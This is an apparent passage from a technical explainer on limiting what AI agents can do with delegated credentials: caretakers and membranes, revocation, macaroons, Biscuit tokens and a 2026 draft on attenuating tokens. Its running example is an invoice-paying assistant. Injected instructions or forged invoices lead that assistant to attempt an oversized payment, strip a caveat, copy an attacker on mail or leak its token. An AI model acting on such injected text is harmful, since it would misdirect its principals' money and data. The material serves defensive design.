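This is the path of the `watch` call, read from right to left. The argument is translated on the way in, the function runs, and the result is translated on the way out. Both translations use the same procedure, run in opposite directions.

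A membrane of this kind can also filter what passes through it. In one example, a library shares a memory cell with its clients, and a new version of the library crashes if the number in the cell isn't positive. To avoid rewriting every client, the library's author puts a membrane between the clients and the library. The clients write to a shadow cell, and the library copies the number across only if it is positive.

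### What revocation can't take back

Even a caretaker proven correct can't stop a call in progress. Swasey and colleagues' version waits for the call to finish. Stefan and Mitchell's rule restricts when the forwarder may send a call, so a call sent just before revocation doesn't violate it, even if the call arrives just after. If the assistant's payment request has already gone to the bank when the bookkeeper revokes access, only the bank can still cancel it.

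Revocation also can't undo what a holder has already done with a capability, as Redell observed. Some of those effects go on producing others. If the assistant had been able to set up a standing order, the bank would keep paying it after the firm had revoked the assistant's access. Somebody also has to decide to revoke access through a caretaker, whereas a token with an expiry date runs out by itself.

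Data can't be recalled. Miller's membrane lets data through unwrapped because, according to a comment in its code, data provides "only irrevocable knowledge". Once the sub-agent has read an invoice, the text is in its context and perhaps in a summary it has sent to the assistant, and revoking access to the folder removes neither. The firm has to decide beforehand what the sub-agent may read and where it may send that information.

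If the data is a password, the holder also keeps the access that the password gives. Stefan and Mitchell demonstrated a similar problem on Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed file system whose capabilities are strings of characters. Its designers intended read-only access to a directory to give only read-only access to anything inside it. But a user with full access to a directory can save its full-access string in a file inside it. A read-only user who opens the file can then use the string to change the whole directory, as Stefan and Mitchell confirmed on the system's public test network.

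A membrane lets text through, so it couldn't have prevented this. It also can't limit the tokens that services send one another over a network, so each token has to contain its own limits.

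## Macaroons: tokens that any holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token from which any holder can make a weaker one without contacting the service that issued it. With a macaroon from the bank, the firm could limit what its assistant can do there over a network. Without one, the firm could run a program that forwards only acceptable requests, as a facet does, but that program would have to be running whenever the assistant needed to pay. The firm could also ask the bank for a weaker token each time it needs one, if the bank offers the limit it wants. The name "macaroon" is a play on cookies, the tokens that browsers send to show that a user has logged in.

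A macaroon contains a list of caveats, which are conditions that must all hold for each request made with it. Its security depends on one cryptographic function, the keyed hash.

### Keyed hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of bits, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole result. A keyed hash also takes a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute the result for a text, and others can't work out the key from results they have seen. HMAC is a standard way of making a keyed hash from an ordinary one, and HMAC-SHA-256 produces 256 bits.

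Services have long used keyed hashes, such as HMAC, to detect tampering. A service sends out a text with its hash, and when the text comes back, it recomputes the hash and checks that the two match. Macaroons also rely on the fact that HMAC's output looks random to anyone without the key, so the output can serve as the key for another HMAC.

### Building the firm's token

Suppose the bank accepts macaroons. It picks a random root key $K$ for the firm, stores it under the identifier `firm-8121`, and hashes the identifier with $K$. The identifier and this hash, called the signature, already form a macaroon. It has no caveats, so it permits everything the bank offers. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (Ptacek, 2024), which describes how the cloud company Fly.io adopted macaroons, advises services never to honor such a token. The bank therefore adds a caveat that limits the macaroon to the firm's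 own account before sending it out.

To add a caveat, the bank hashes the caveat's text, using the current signature as the key, and replaces that signature with the result. The firm then adds three caveats in the same way.

| Added by | Text | Key | New signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | `firm-8121` | $K$ | $\sigma_0$ |
| Bank | `account = 4471` | $\sigma_0$ | $\sigma_1$ |
| Firm | `operation = pay` | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ |
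| Firm | `payee in {stationer, courier, cleaner}` | $\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_3$ |
| Firm | `amount <= 500` | $\sigma_3$ | $\sigma_4$ |

The assistant receives the identifier, the four caveats in plain text, and $\sigma_4$. The earlier signatures are not in the token. In JavaScript, both operations take a few lines:

```js
import { createHmac, timingSafeEqual } from "node:crypto";

const hmac = (key, text) =>
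  createHmac("sha256", key).update(text).digest();

function mint(rootKey, id) {
  return { id, caveats: [], sig: hmac(rootKey, id) };
}

function addCaveat(m, caveat) {
  return {
    id: m.id,
    caveats: [...m.caveats, caveat],
    sig: hmac(m.sig, caveat)
  };
}
```

`mint` needs the root key, but `addCaveat` needs only the macaroon. The firm could therefore write its three caveats without asking the bank, and the assistant can add more without asking the firm. gtank's *A Macaroons Reading List* gives the example of an archiving service that should read a user's GitHub repositories but not change them. If GitHub used macaroons, the user would add a read-only caveat to their token and pass it to the service without involving GitHub.

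### Why a recipient can't remove a caveat

Suppose a forged invoice persuades the assistant to try a payment of €5,000. The bank would refuse it because of the last caveat, so the assistant tries to delete that caveat from the token. The shortened token needs the signature $\sigma_3$. The assistant knows that

$$\sigma_4 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_3, \texttt{"amount <= 500"}),$$

and it knows the text and the result, but it can't work backwards to the key. Changing 500 to 5000 also requires $\sigma_3$, and starting again from a bare identifier requires $K$.

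Adding a caveat can't widen the token either, because the bank requires all of them to hold. If $R(m)$ is the set of requests that the original macaroon permits and $C_i$ is the set of requests that satisfy caveat $i$, the macaroon with $n$ further caveats permits

$$R(m) \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n.$$

This is a subset of $R(m)$ whatever the caveats are. If the assistant adds `amount <= 600`, the limit of €500 still applies, so nobody has to check whether the new limit is narrower than the old one.

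These protections work only against someone who has never had the wider token. As Madden points out in *Introduction to Macaroons* (2024), a client adds a caveat to a copy and still has the unrestricted original. If the firm gave the assistant the token with signature $\sigma_1$ and instructed it to add the limits before each payment, an injected instruction could make it skip that step. The firm therefore has to add the limits in ordinary code and keep $\sigma_1$ where the assistant can't read it.

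A client can also narrow its own token to limit the damage from theft. A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. Just before each payment, the program that sends the assistant's requests can add caveats that restrict the token to the exact payee and amount and make it expire in 30 seconds. Someone who intercepts that request gets a token that permits little beyond the payment already under way.

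### How the bank checks a request

The assistant sends the bank its macaroon and a request to pay the stationer €120. The bank then does the following:

1. It looks up the root key $K$ under the identifier and computes $\sigma_0$.
2. It takes the first caveat, `account = 4471`, and checks it against the request.
3. It hashes the caveat's text with $\sigma_0$ to get $\sigma_1$.
4. It repeats the check and the hash for each remaining caveat.
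5. It compares the last result with the signature in the macaroon and makes the payment only if they match.

```js
function verify(m, rootKey, request) {
  let sig = hmac(rootKey, m.id);
  for (const caveat of m.caveats) {
    if (!holds(caveat, request)) return false;
    sig = hmac(sig, caveat);
  }
  return timingSafeEqual(sig, m.sig);
}
```

The time `timingSafeEqual` takes to compare two values doesn't reveal how many bytes match. The bank stores nothing about the firm's caveats or any tokens made from the one it issued. It needs only the root key, because the token contains everything else.

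The program's most important rule is that `holds` must return false for any caveat it doesn't recognize. If the bank ignored unknown caveats, the firm could add a limit that had no effect. *Macaroons are Better Than Cookies!*, the manual for the open-source library libmacaroons, demonstrates the rule with another bank. The verifier in that example has functions that check the account, the customer's email address and the time. It also accepts a token to which the customer has added `action = deposit`, because the bank has supplied the information that this request is a deposit. But if the customer adds `OS = Windows XP`, the verifier refuses the request because it has no information about that caveat.

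### What a caveat can refer to

The cryptography treats a caveat as a string of characters. The target service, here the bank, interprets that string when it checks the token. Birgisson and colleagues let each service define its own caveat language, but recommend a shared library for common caveats such as expiry times and network addresses. A firm can therefore use only caveats that its bank has programmed. If the bank checks amounts but not invoice numbers, it will reject any token with the caveat `invoice = 2207`.

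The service can check a caveat only against the context of the request. The bank sees the payee, the amount, the time on its own clock, and the network address the request came from. It doesn't see the invoice or the conversation that led the assistant to pay it, so it can't test a condition such as "pay only for goods we received".

A service can't check some caveats from the request alone. Lightning Labs, which makes software for bitcoin payments, documents a macaroon for its Loop service that limits the holder to two operations and a monthly volume of 200 million satoshis, or two bitcoins. The token contains the limit but doesn't record how much the holder has moved, so the service has to keep count.

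Adding an operation to a service can also give old macaroons more authority than intended. Birgisson and colleagues imagine a storage service that at first only lets clients read and later adds a delete operation. Old macaroons may have no caveat about operations, because reading was the only one, and these would now permit deletion. The service should refuse the new operation to old tokens, or put its version number in a caveat from the start. The firm's `operation = pay` caveat would stop its token from being used to set up standing orders if the bank introduced them.

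### Third-party caveats

The firm might want its bookkeeper to approve each payment. An ordinary caveat can't do this, because the proof of approval has to come from someone other than the client. Madden points out in *Macaroon access tokens for OAuth* (2020) that if approval consisted of a caveat with the details of the payment, the client could add that caveat itself and approve its own payments.

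Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation is the third-party caveat, which requires a discharge, a proof from a named outside service. In this example, the service is a small approval program that shows payments to the bookkeeper and shares a secret key $K_A$ with the firm. The bank has no connection with the program and need not know that it exists.

The firm adds this caveat before it gives the assistant the token, while the signature is still $\sigma_4$:

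1. It picks a new random key $r$, the caveat key.
2. It encrypts $r$ and the condition "the bookkeeper approves" with $K_A$. Ptacek calls the result the ticket, and only the approval program can read it.
3. It encrypts $r$ again, this time with $\sigma_4$. Ptacek calls this copy the challenge, and the bank can read it because the bank can recompute $\sigma_4$.
4. It puts both into the caveat and computes the new signature, $\sigma_5 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_4, \text{challenge} :: \text{ticket})$, where $::$ joins the two.

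The two encrypted copies let the approval program and the bank obtain the same key without communicating. The assistant carries both copies but cannot decrypt either, because it has $\sigma_5$ but not $\sigma_4$ or $K_A$.

When the assistant wants to pay the stationer €120, it sends the ticket and the payment details to the approval program. The program decrypts the ticket, finds the condition, and asks the bookkeeper. If she agrees, the program makes the discharge, which is itself a macaroon, with $r$ as its root key and the ticket as its identifier. The program can add ordinary caveats to the discharge. In Madden's prototype, these set an expiry time a minute away and fix the details of the one payment, so an assistant that got approval for €120 can't use the discharge to pay €480.

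The assistant sends the bank both macaroons, and the bank's check gets longer:

1. It works through the first four caveats as before, which gives it $\sigma_4$.
2. It reaches the third-party caveat and decrypts the challenge with $\sigma_4$ to recover $r$.
3. It looks for a discharge whose identifier is the ticket.
4. It recomputes the discharge's signature from $r$, checking each of the discharge's caveats against the payment.
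5. It finishes the main macaroon and compares its signature with $\sigma_5$.

Before sending the discharge, the assistant's software must also bind it to the main macaroon, because an unbound discharge works with any macaroon that contains the same ticket and caveat key. Birgisson and colleagues describe a client that is tricked into sending its request to a phishing site. The site's owner could then use the discharge with their own macaroon. To prevent this, the client replaces the discharge's signature $\delta$ with $H(\delta :: \sigma_5)$, where $H$ is an ordinary hash, and the bank does the same calculation before comparing signatures. The discharge now works only with the macaroon whose signature is $\sigma_5$.

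Binding doesn't limit how often the assistant can use the discharge. During the minute it is valid, the assistant could send the same €120 payment several times. The approval program can prevent this by including a transaction number in the discharge, as Madden suggests, provided the bank refuses to process the same number twice.

The approval program might take hours to answer if the bookkeeper is out. Fly.io's *Third Party Discharge Protocol* (2024) covers this case. The program can return the discharge at once, send the client a web address where a person has to act, or give the client an unguessable address to check periodically. If the person says no, the client finds the message "user rejected approval" at the address it has been checking.

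A discharge can contain third-party caveats too. The approval program could require a further discharge from a fraud-checking service, and the bank would then check both discharges. A ledger that counts payments could also be a third party. But each added service has to be working. Madden's 2024 slides warn that designers easily overuse third-party caveats, and mention that the company Chain brought down its own system because the program issuing its discharges was too slow.

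Madden compares this design with a proposed extension to OAuth, the protocol that lets users give an app access to their account at another service. Under that proposal, an app asks the bank for a new token for every payment, and the token lists the payment's details. Madden objects that the user then has no lasting grant to revoke, and that any app registered with the bank can show the user a payment request. With a macaroon, the user once grants an app the right to request payments and can revoke it later, and each payment still needs approval. Madden acknowledges that others in the discussion disagree.

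### Alternatives and exclusions

The bookkeeper would have to approve even €6 courier bills. The firm would rather require "at most €100, or approved", but it can't express "or" with a list in which every caveat must hold. Birgisson and colleagues suggest marking each list of caveats as "all of these" or "any of these", so that caveats can form a logical formula. They had in mind a client that can choose between several login services.

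The firm can get the same result without changing the format. It could make two macaroons from the bank's token, one limited to €100 and one that requires approval. Or the approval program could answer small requests by itself, with a discharge that contains the caveat `amount <= 100`, and ask the bookkeeper only about larger ones.

Negation causes more trouble. A caveat such as "valid only without a discharge from the fraud department" would be useless, because the holder chooses which discharges to send and would leave that one out. Birgisson and colleagues object to such caveats for a different reason, which is that their meaning becomes unclear when the excluded discharge has third-party caveats of its own. They would allow "not" only inside an ordinary condition, such as an operation that is neither write nor delete. But if the service later adds another harmful operation, that condition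 would permit it, so it's safer to list what is allowed.

### Revoking a macaroon

Since the bank keeps no list of the tokens that people have made from its own, it can't look one up and delete it. Birgisson and colleagues offer several ways around this:

- **Short lives.** Macaroons are cheap enough to make that each can expire within seconds.
- **Shared records.** The service can delete the root key from its database, or keep a list of revoked identifiers.
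- **Fresh discharges.** A third-party caveat can name a revocation service, which issues discharges that last a few minutes. To revoke the token, the service stops issuing them.

One discharge can serve many tokens. For example, a browser that holds hundreds of macaroons for images at the same service, all with an identical revocation caveat, needs only a single short-lived discharge for them.

These methods differ in what they cut off. Every macaroon made from the firm's token has the same identifier, so revoking `firm-8121` ends the access of the assistant, the bookkeeper's own software and anything else the firm has connected. In Redell's family tree of capabilities, withdrawing one capability affects only its descendants. To revoke only the assistant's access with macaroons, the firm must add a revocation caveat when it makes the assistant's copy, so, as with caretakers, it has to decide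 beforehand what it might want to take back.

Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities because holding one may not be enough to get access. The service may also require a discharge, or check that whoever shared a file still owns it. The distinction seems slight, since programmers count a caretaker as a capability even though it can also refuse its holder's requests.

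### The 2014 measurements

Designers already had tokens based on public-key signatures, which were more flexible than macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues say that macaroons' only real advantages over these tokens are efficiency and ease of adoption. They measured the difference in efficiency on a 2.33 GHz Intel Core 2 server, using 1024-bit keys for RSA, then the most common signature scheme.

| Operation | Time in microseconds |
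|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 2.8 |
| Check an RSA signature | 27 |
| Make an RSA signature | 458 |
| Make a new RSA key pair | 54,000 |

The last row mattered most to them because a public-key version of macaroons needs a new key pair for every narrowing, and one processor core could make only 18 pairs a second. Their prototype for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, took 19.4 microseconds to mint a macaroon, 56.3 to add a caveat and 68.9 to verify. Most of that time was spent handling data rather than on cryptography. In a test application that served images, checking a macaroon with four caveats added 470 microseconds to each request. Getting a login discharge from another frame in the same browser added about 3 milliseconds.

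These numbers are out of date, because 1024-bit RSA keys are now too short to be safe and newer signature schemes generate key pairs far faster.

### Security proofs

López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, set out to prove that nobody can remove a caveat. The proof uses a game in which an attacker may have macaroons issued and extended with any caveats, and may ask to see some of them. The attacker wins by producing a valid macaroon that isn't an extension of any they have seen. Deleting a caveat counts as a win because the shortened macaroon is a parent of one the attacker saw, not an extension of it.

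The proof then replaces the chain of hashes with a truly random function. An attacker facing random signatures of $n$ bits can only guess, so

$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le 2^{-n} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's chance of telling the real chain from the random function. If the keyed hash is good, $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

The theorem assumes that an attacker who asks to see both a macaroon and one made from it asks for the wider one first. López-Alt describes this as assuming that each corrupt party was corrupt from the beginning. In a chain of agents, the proof therefore covers a hostile sub-agent, but not an attacker who studies the sub-agent's token and then, because of what they learn, breaks into the assistant. Nobody has shown such an attack, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The proof also gives no concrete figure for $\varepsilon$, which López-Alt leaves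 to an analysis of each use.

A second theorem covers discharges. It requires that the ticket's encryption prevent anyone from altering the ticket in a meaningful way, a requirement implementers could easily miss. Otherwise an attacker could change a ticket to contain a related key, submit it, and get a discharge signed with that key, which might help in forging others. Birgisson and colleagues credit López-Alt's proofs with showing that the encryption must detect tampering. A third theorem combines the first two to cover complete macaroons with their discharges.

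Valid signatures don't ensure that the bank's code interprets caveats correctly. If the code misreads `amount <= 500`, as Mellafe Zuvic's early checker did when the amount was "not a number", the money still leaves the account even though all the signatures are valid.

### Macaroons in use

Few companies have adopted macaroons. Fly.io, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world, says it is the largest user of macaroons on the internet. It took more than two years to replace its old tokens, which gave access to a customer's whole account. Its caveats specify an organization, app or machine and the permitted actions, so a customer can make a token for an auditor by adding a read-only caveat to an ordinary one.

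Ptacek (2025), in *Operationalizing Macaroons*, reports that customers seldom narrow their tokens: "users don't really take advantage of token features." The company itself narrows tokens much more often. For the invoice firm, this suggests that the software connecting the agent should add the caveats, since the firm's staff probably won't.

Fly.io nearly left out third-party caveats, and Ptacek was later glad that it hadn't. Every user's token has a third-party caveat that requires a discharge from the login service. The main token defines what the holder may do, but a thief can't use it without also logging in, so customers can almost safely email it to each other. Fly.io's engineers also built a bot for the chat service Slack that issues discharges. Fly.io's servers have no connection to Slack, but they accept the bot's discharges because they can verify them cryptographically.

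Programs that run unattended can't log in, so they need a different token. A user's software presents a token with a valid login discharge to Fly.io's central token service, which returns a copy without the login caveat or expiry date. The service can remove caveats, unlike any holder, because it has the root keys. The copy is dangerous, but the program that receives it can immediately add a caveat that ties it to one machine. An attacker who breaks into a server then gets only the tokens used on that server.

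Madden built support for macaroons into an access-management product at ForgeRock, and PingAM still has it. Ping Identity's *Macaroons*, part of the product's current manual, lists four kinds of caveat that the server enforces. They limit the token's scope, its expiry time, the services that may accept it, and the client certificate to which it is bound. The last requires the holder to prove possession of a key, so a stolen copy of the token can't be used without that key. The server passes other caveats, such as the details of a payment, unevaluated to the service that received the token, and that service has to enforce them.

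The manual also notes that caveats have no standard format. Fly.io wrote its own implementation partly because the existing open-source libraries treat caveats as plain strings, and its engineers wanted each caveat to have a fixed type and an unambiguous meaning. Without a standard format, one company's software can't use another's macaroons, and an agent that works with ten services would need ten sets of caveats.

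### Anyone who can verify can forge

The worst drawback of macaroons is that, as Ptacek puts it, "If you can verify a Macaroon, you can generate one." This is because the signature is a keyed hash. To check it, the bank has to compute it from the root key, and anyone with the root key can compute a valid signature for any list of caveats, including an empty one.

This is acceptable for a service with one server, but Fly.io has thousands, and an attacker who took over any server that held the root keys could have made tokens for every customer. The company therefore keeps the root keys, one for each customer organization, in a separate program of about 5,000 lines that runs on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. The other servers send tokens to this program to have their signatures checked, and evaluate the caveats themselves. They also have to verify that the replies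 come from this program, because an attacker who could fake an approval wouldn't need to forge a token.

Checking a token this way can require a message across an ocean. Fly.io avoids most of these trips by caching results, and more than 98 percent of checks never reach the central program. The chain of hashes also lets a server that has verified a macaroon use its signature to check any narrower macaroon made from it, without another trip. Caching slows revocation, however. Servers regularly query the central program for revoked tokens, and discard all their cached results if they lose contact for too long. Until its next query, a server can still accept a revoked token, much as the forwarder in Stefan and Mitchell's attack acted on an old answer.

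PingAM also keeps the signing key in one place, and services send it tokens to check. Neither arrangement lets an outsider verify a token on their own. The assistant can read the caveats on the token the firm gave it, but can't tell whether the signature is genuine until it tries to use the token. If the assistant passed a token to an agent at another company, that agent would also need the bank to check it.

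The keys for discharges have a similar weakness. When the bank checks the bookkeeper's approval, it learns the caveat key $r$ and could then forge approvals for any other macaroon that used the same $r$. This is harmless if the other macaroon is also for the bank, which already controls its own service, but not if it is for the firm's payroll provider. Birgisson and colleagues therefore advise using a new caveat key each time.

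The 2014 macaroons paper also outlines a version with public-key signatures. The service signs each token with a private key, and anyone can check the token with the matching public key but can't forge one. The paper describes this version as too slow for general use at the time. Biscuit and other later tokens use public-key signatures.

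## Biscuit and other signed tokens: checking that a child is narrower than its parent

With public-key signatures, the bank would sign its tokens with a private key and publish a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. Its servers, or an agent at another company, could then verify a token without holding anything an attacker could use to forge more.

The firm can't add a limit to an ordinary signed token, because any change to the text invalidates the signature and only the bank can make a new one. Biscuit, an open-source token format that began at the hosting company Clever Cloud, solves this by using a new key pair for each block of text that a holder adds.

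### A new key pair for each block

As the documentation of Biscuit's Rust library explains, each signature covers a block's content and the public key for checking the next block. Let $s_0$ and $p_0$ be the bank's private and public keys.

1. The bank writes the first block, $B_0$, and makes a fresh key pair, $s_1$ and $p_1$. It signs $B_0$ and $p_1$ together with $s_0$, and sends the firm the signed block along with $s_1$.
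2. The firm writes its limits in a second block, $B_1$, and makes another pair, $s_2$ and $p_2$. It signs $B_1$ and $p_2$ with $s_1$.
3. The firm gives the assistant both signed blocks and $s_2$, but not $s_1$.

The signature of each block is therefore

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}(s_i,\; B_i :: p_{i+1}).$$

Anyone who knows $p_0$ can check the first signature, which covers $p_1$, then use $p_1$ to check the second, and so on. Finally, they check that the private key at the end of the token matches the last public key. If the assistant cuts off $B_1$ to escape the firm's limits, the shortened token must end with $s_1$, which the assistant never received. Macaroons give the same protection by leaving out the earlier signatures.

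The assistant can use $s_2$ to add a block of its own. To prevent that, the firm can seal the token by making a final signature with $s_2$ and then leaving $s_2$ out of the token. Sealed or not, a Biscuit is a bearer token, like a macaroon.

### The firm's limits in Datalog

A macaroon's caveats can be in any language the service chooses. Biscuit comes with one, a version of the logic language Datalog. Biscuit's specification defines four kinds of statement:

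- **Facts** state something about particular values, such as `payee("stationer")`.
- **Rules** derive new facts from existing ones.
- **Checks** are queries that have to find matching facts. If any check fails, the service refuses the request.
- **Policies** allow or deny the request once the checks have passed. Only the service can write them, and the first one that matches decides. If none matches, the service refuses.

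The firm's token could contain these two blocks:

```
// Block 0, from the bank
right($a, "read") <- account($a), owner("firm-8121", $a);
right($a, "pay") <- account($a), owner("firm-8121", $a);

// Block 1, from the firm
check if account("4471"), operation("pay");
check if payee($p), ["stationer", "courier", "cleaner"].contains($p);
check if amount($c), $c <= 50000;
check if time($t), $t < 2027-01-01T00:00:00Z;
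```

The bank's rules let the holder read and pay from any account the firm owns. The firm's checks narrow this to payments from one account. Biscuit has integers but no decimals, so the amounts are in cents. Using integers also rules out the "not a number" value that got past Mellafe Zuvic's early checker.

When the assistant asks to pay the stationer €120, the bank adds what it knows about the request, and a policy:

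```
account("4471");
owner("firm-8121", "4471");
operation("pay");
payee("stationer");
amount(12000);
time(2026-12-05T10:15:00Z);

allow if account($a), operation($o), right($a, $o);
```

After verifying the signatures, the bank applies the rules until they produce no new facts. Here they produce `right("4471", "pay")` and `right("4471", "read")`. All four checks pass, the policy matches, and the bank pays. If a forged invoice leads the assistant to request €5,000, the bank supplies `amount(500000)` instead, the third check fails, and the bank refuses.

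The wording of a check matters. Suppose the firm's mail service also accepts Biscuits and supplies one `recipient` fact for each address on a message. The firm wants mail to go only to the bookkeeper, and writes:

```
check if recipient($r), $r == "books@firm.example";
```

An injected instruction then makes the assistant copy an attacker on a message to the bookkeeper. The check passes because `check if` needs only one matching fact, and the bookkeeper's address supplies it. The firm should have written `check all`, which requires every recipient to satisfy the condition.

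### Why a later block can't widen the token

Blocks can contain facts, and the assistant can add blocks. It might therefore try to grant itself a right, or to fool the firm's check while paying somebody else:

```
// Block 2, from the assistant
right("4471", "close");
payee("stationer");
```

Neither line works. By default, the checks in a block can use only facts from the first block, their own block and the service. The service's policies can use only facts from the first block and the service itself. The bank's policy therefore cannot use the new right, and the firm's check cannot use the false payee.

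The assistant could also try to disguise a fact by deriving it with a rule. To prevent this, Biscuit records the origin of each fact, which is the set of all blocks that contributed to it. If a rule in block $b$ derives a fact $f$ from the facts $f_1, \dots, f_k$, then

$$\mathrm{origin}(f) = \{b\} \cup \mathrm{origin}(f_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{origin}(f_k).$$

A check can use $f$ only if it trusts every block in this set. Every fact that block 2 contributes to has block 2 in its origin, and no earlier check or policy trusts block 2. The earlier checks and policies therefore give the same results as before, and block 2 can affect the decision only by adding its own checks. As with macaroons, the set of permitted requests can only shrink.

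A check can make a deliberate exception by naming a public key. It then also trusts blocks that carry a signature made with the matching private key. The firm can use this to require the bookkeeper's approval:

```
check if payment($n), approved($n) trusting ed25519/7d3a91c4;
```

(A real key is longer.) The assistant gets a signed block containing `approved("P-1204")` from the bookkeeper's program and adds it to the token. The block serves the same purpose as a macaroon's discharge, but the bank has only the public key, so it can check approvals without being able to forge them. The exception needs care because if the bank named a key in its own policy, the owner of that key could grant new rights.

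Biscuit also makes it easier to revoke one holder's access. Each block's signature is also its revocation identifier, so the bank can put the signature of the assistant's block on a list and refuse every token that contains the block, including any that the assistant has made for others. The firm's other tokens keep working. With macaroons, the firm would have had to add a revocation caveat beforehand. The list is separate from the token, however, and Biscuit's README leaves the service to maintain it.

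### Conjunction and subsumption

Macaroons and Biscuit guarantee narrowing by conjunction. The service requires every condition in the chain to hold and never compares one with another. A child token with a limit of €600 is valid, but the firm's limit of €500 still applies.

The alternative is subsumption, in which each token states its limits in full and the enforcement point compares every child with its parent. If a child permits anything its parent forbids, the enforcement point rejects the whole chain, as it would with the €600 token. If every comparison succeeds, it only has to test the request against the last token.

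With subsumption, an agent can read everything it may do from one token, and a mistake like the €600 limit shows up as an error. An auditor can also confirm, without running the bank's code, that every step narrowed the limits. But the enforcement point must be able to determine from the limits alone that the child's lie within the parent's, and a bug in that comparison can let a child widen its authority, a risk that conjunction avoids because it doesn't compare limits.

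### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token for agents that relies on subsumption. Holders can narrow these tokens offline, whereas Token Exchange, OAuth's existing way to narrow a token, involves a server at every step. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) group that maintains OAuth. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, a company that has built an implementation.

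Each token lists the tools that an agent may call and a constraint on each argument. The assistant's might contain:

```json
"pay": {
  "payee": {
    "constraint_type": "one_of",
    "values": ["stationer", "courier", "cleaner"]
  },
  "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 500 }
}
```

The version of June 2026, the newest, has nine types of constraint:

| Type | What the argument must be | What a child of the same type must do |
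|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One given value | Keep the value |
| `range` | A number within the bounds | Stay within the parent's bounds |
| `one_of` | A value on the list | List no new values |
| `not_one_of` | Any value not on the list | Exclude at least the same values |
| `contains` | An array that includes every listed item | Require at least the same items |
| `subset` | An array of listed items only | Allow no new items |
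| `wildcard` | Anything | Nothing |
| `all` | A value that meets every nested constraint | Keep or tighten each constraint, and optionally add more |
| `any` | A value that meets at least one nested constraint | Fit each alternative within one of the parent's |

`subset` handles the case that tripped up the firm's email check, since it applies to every address in a list of recipients.

Suppose the assistant hands one bill, €120 for the stationer, to a second agent that makes payments. It gives that agent a child token:

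```json
"pay": {
  "payee": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "stationer" },
  "amount": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 120 }
}
```

The enforcement point accepts this pair. Both tokens list the tool `pay` and constrain the same two arguments. The rules allow a child to replace its parent's `one_of` list with an `exact` value from that list, and "stationer" is on the list. They also allow a child to replace a `range` with an `exact` number within it, and 120 is between 0 and 500.

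Suppose the assistant wants the second agent to pay anyone except the cleaner, and writes the payee constraint as `not_one_of` "cleaner". The bank will pay only the three suppliers registered for this account. In practice, the child token would therefore allow payments only to the stationer and the courier, both of whom the parent allows. The enforcement point must still reject the child token, because it compares only the two tokens, and "anyone except the cleaner" includes an attacker. Niyikiza notes that nobody can verify such a pair "without domain knowledge", which here means the bank's list of payees. The assistant can avoid the problem by listing the two suppliers by name.

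The draft makes every pair of types invalid unless its rules explicitly permit it, so it rejects some children even when no information is missing. A child that allows only the amounts 20 and 50, written as `one_of`, fails under a parent `range` of 0 to 500. A child that allows only the stationer fails under a parent that allows anyone except the cleaner. A short program could prove both children narrower, but Niyikiza wants rules simple enough that any two implementations always agree.

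A child must also constrain exactly the same arguments as its parent, because once a token constrains any argument of a tool, a call has to include all the constrained arguments and no others. For the assistant to limit the second agent to invoice 2207, the firm would have had to list `invoice` as an argument from the start, with a `wildcard` if any value was acceptable. By contrast, a Biscuit's holder can add a check on anything the bank reports about the request, whether or not an earlier block mentioned it.

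### Which constraints a checker can compare

Niyikiza's first version, from March 2026, also allowed file-name patterns, regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text), formulas in a language called CEL, and negation. It defined no general way to compare two regular expressions, so a child couldn't narrow its parent's expression and had to repeat it exactly. The June version drops all four types, so the firm can't use the basic types to give its sub-agent access to "any file in the invoice folder" and has to list the invoices one by one.

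Designers can register further types if they supply a procedure for comparing them. The procedure has to finish for every input and give the same answer in every implementation. It also has to be sound. If it accepts a child constraint $c'$ under a parent constraint $c$, then

$$\text{for every value } v,\quad c'(v) \Rightarrow c(v).$$

The check may reject a child that is narrower than its parent, but it must never accept one that is wider. The June draft sketches a type for folders. A child's folder must be the parent's folder or lie beneath it, and the comparison first resolves any `..` in the path, since `/invoices/../payroll` begins with `/invoices` but leads to `/payroll`.

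### Six conditions on every chain

Comparing limits proves nothing if an agent can swap in a different parent or sign with somebody else's key. The draft therefore sets six conditions, which it calls invariants, on every chain:

1. **Delegation authority.** Each token contains its holder's public key, and only that holder can sign a child.
2. **Depth.** A counter rises by one at each step and can't exceed a maximum. Holders can lower the maximum but not raise it.
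3. **Lifetime.** A child can't outlast its parent.
4. **Capability.** The child's tools and constraints must lie within the parent's, according to the rules above.
5. **Linkage.** The child contains a hash of its parent.
6. **Proof of possession.** The agent that makes a call must sign it with the key to which the last token is bound.

The fifth condition covers a case that the others don't. Suppose the assistant holds two tokens with the same limits, one for November's invoices and one for December's, and makes a child from the November token. Without the hash, somebody could present that child as a descendant of the December token, because the same key signed it and the limits fit. The child wouldn't gain any new tools, but the bank would associate its payments with the wrong task, and revoking the November token wouldn't stop those payments.

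Proof of possession matters especially for agents, because their tokens can end up in a model's context, in tool results or in messages to other agents. An injected instruction might make the assistant paste its token into an email. The recipient would still need the private key to use the token, and the assistant couldn't leak that key if the firm's software kept it where the model can't read it.

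The signature for each call covers the tool, its arguments, the time and a fresh identifier. The enforcement point accepts signatures up to about 30 seconds old, so someone who intercepts one could repeat the call within that time. For payments and other irreversible actions, the draft requires the enforcement point to record the identifiers it has seen. The bank can verify the chain offline, but if it has several servers, they need to share this record.

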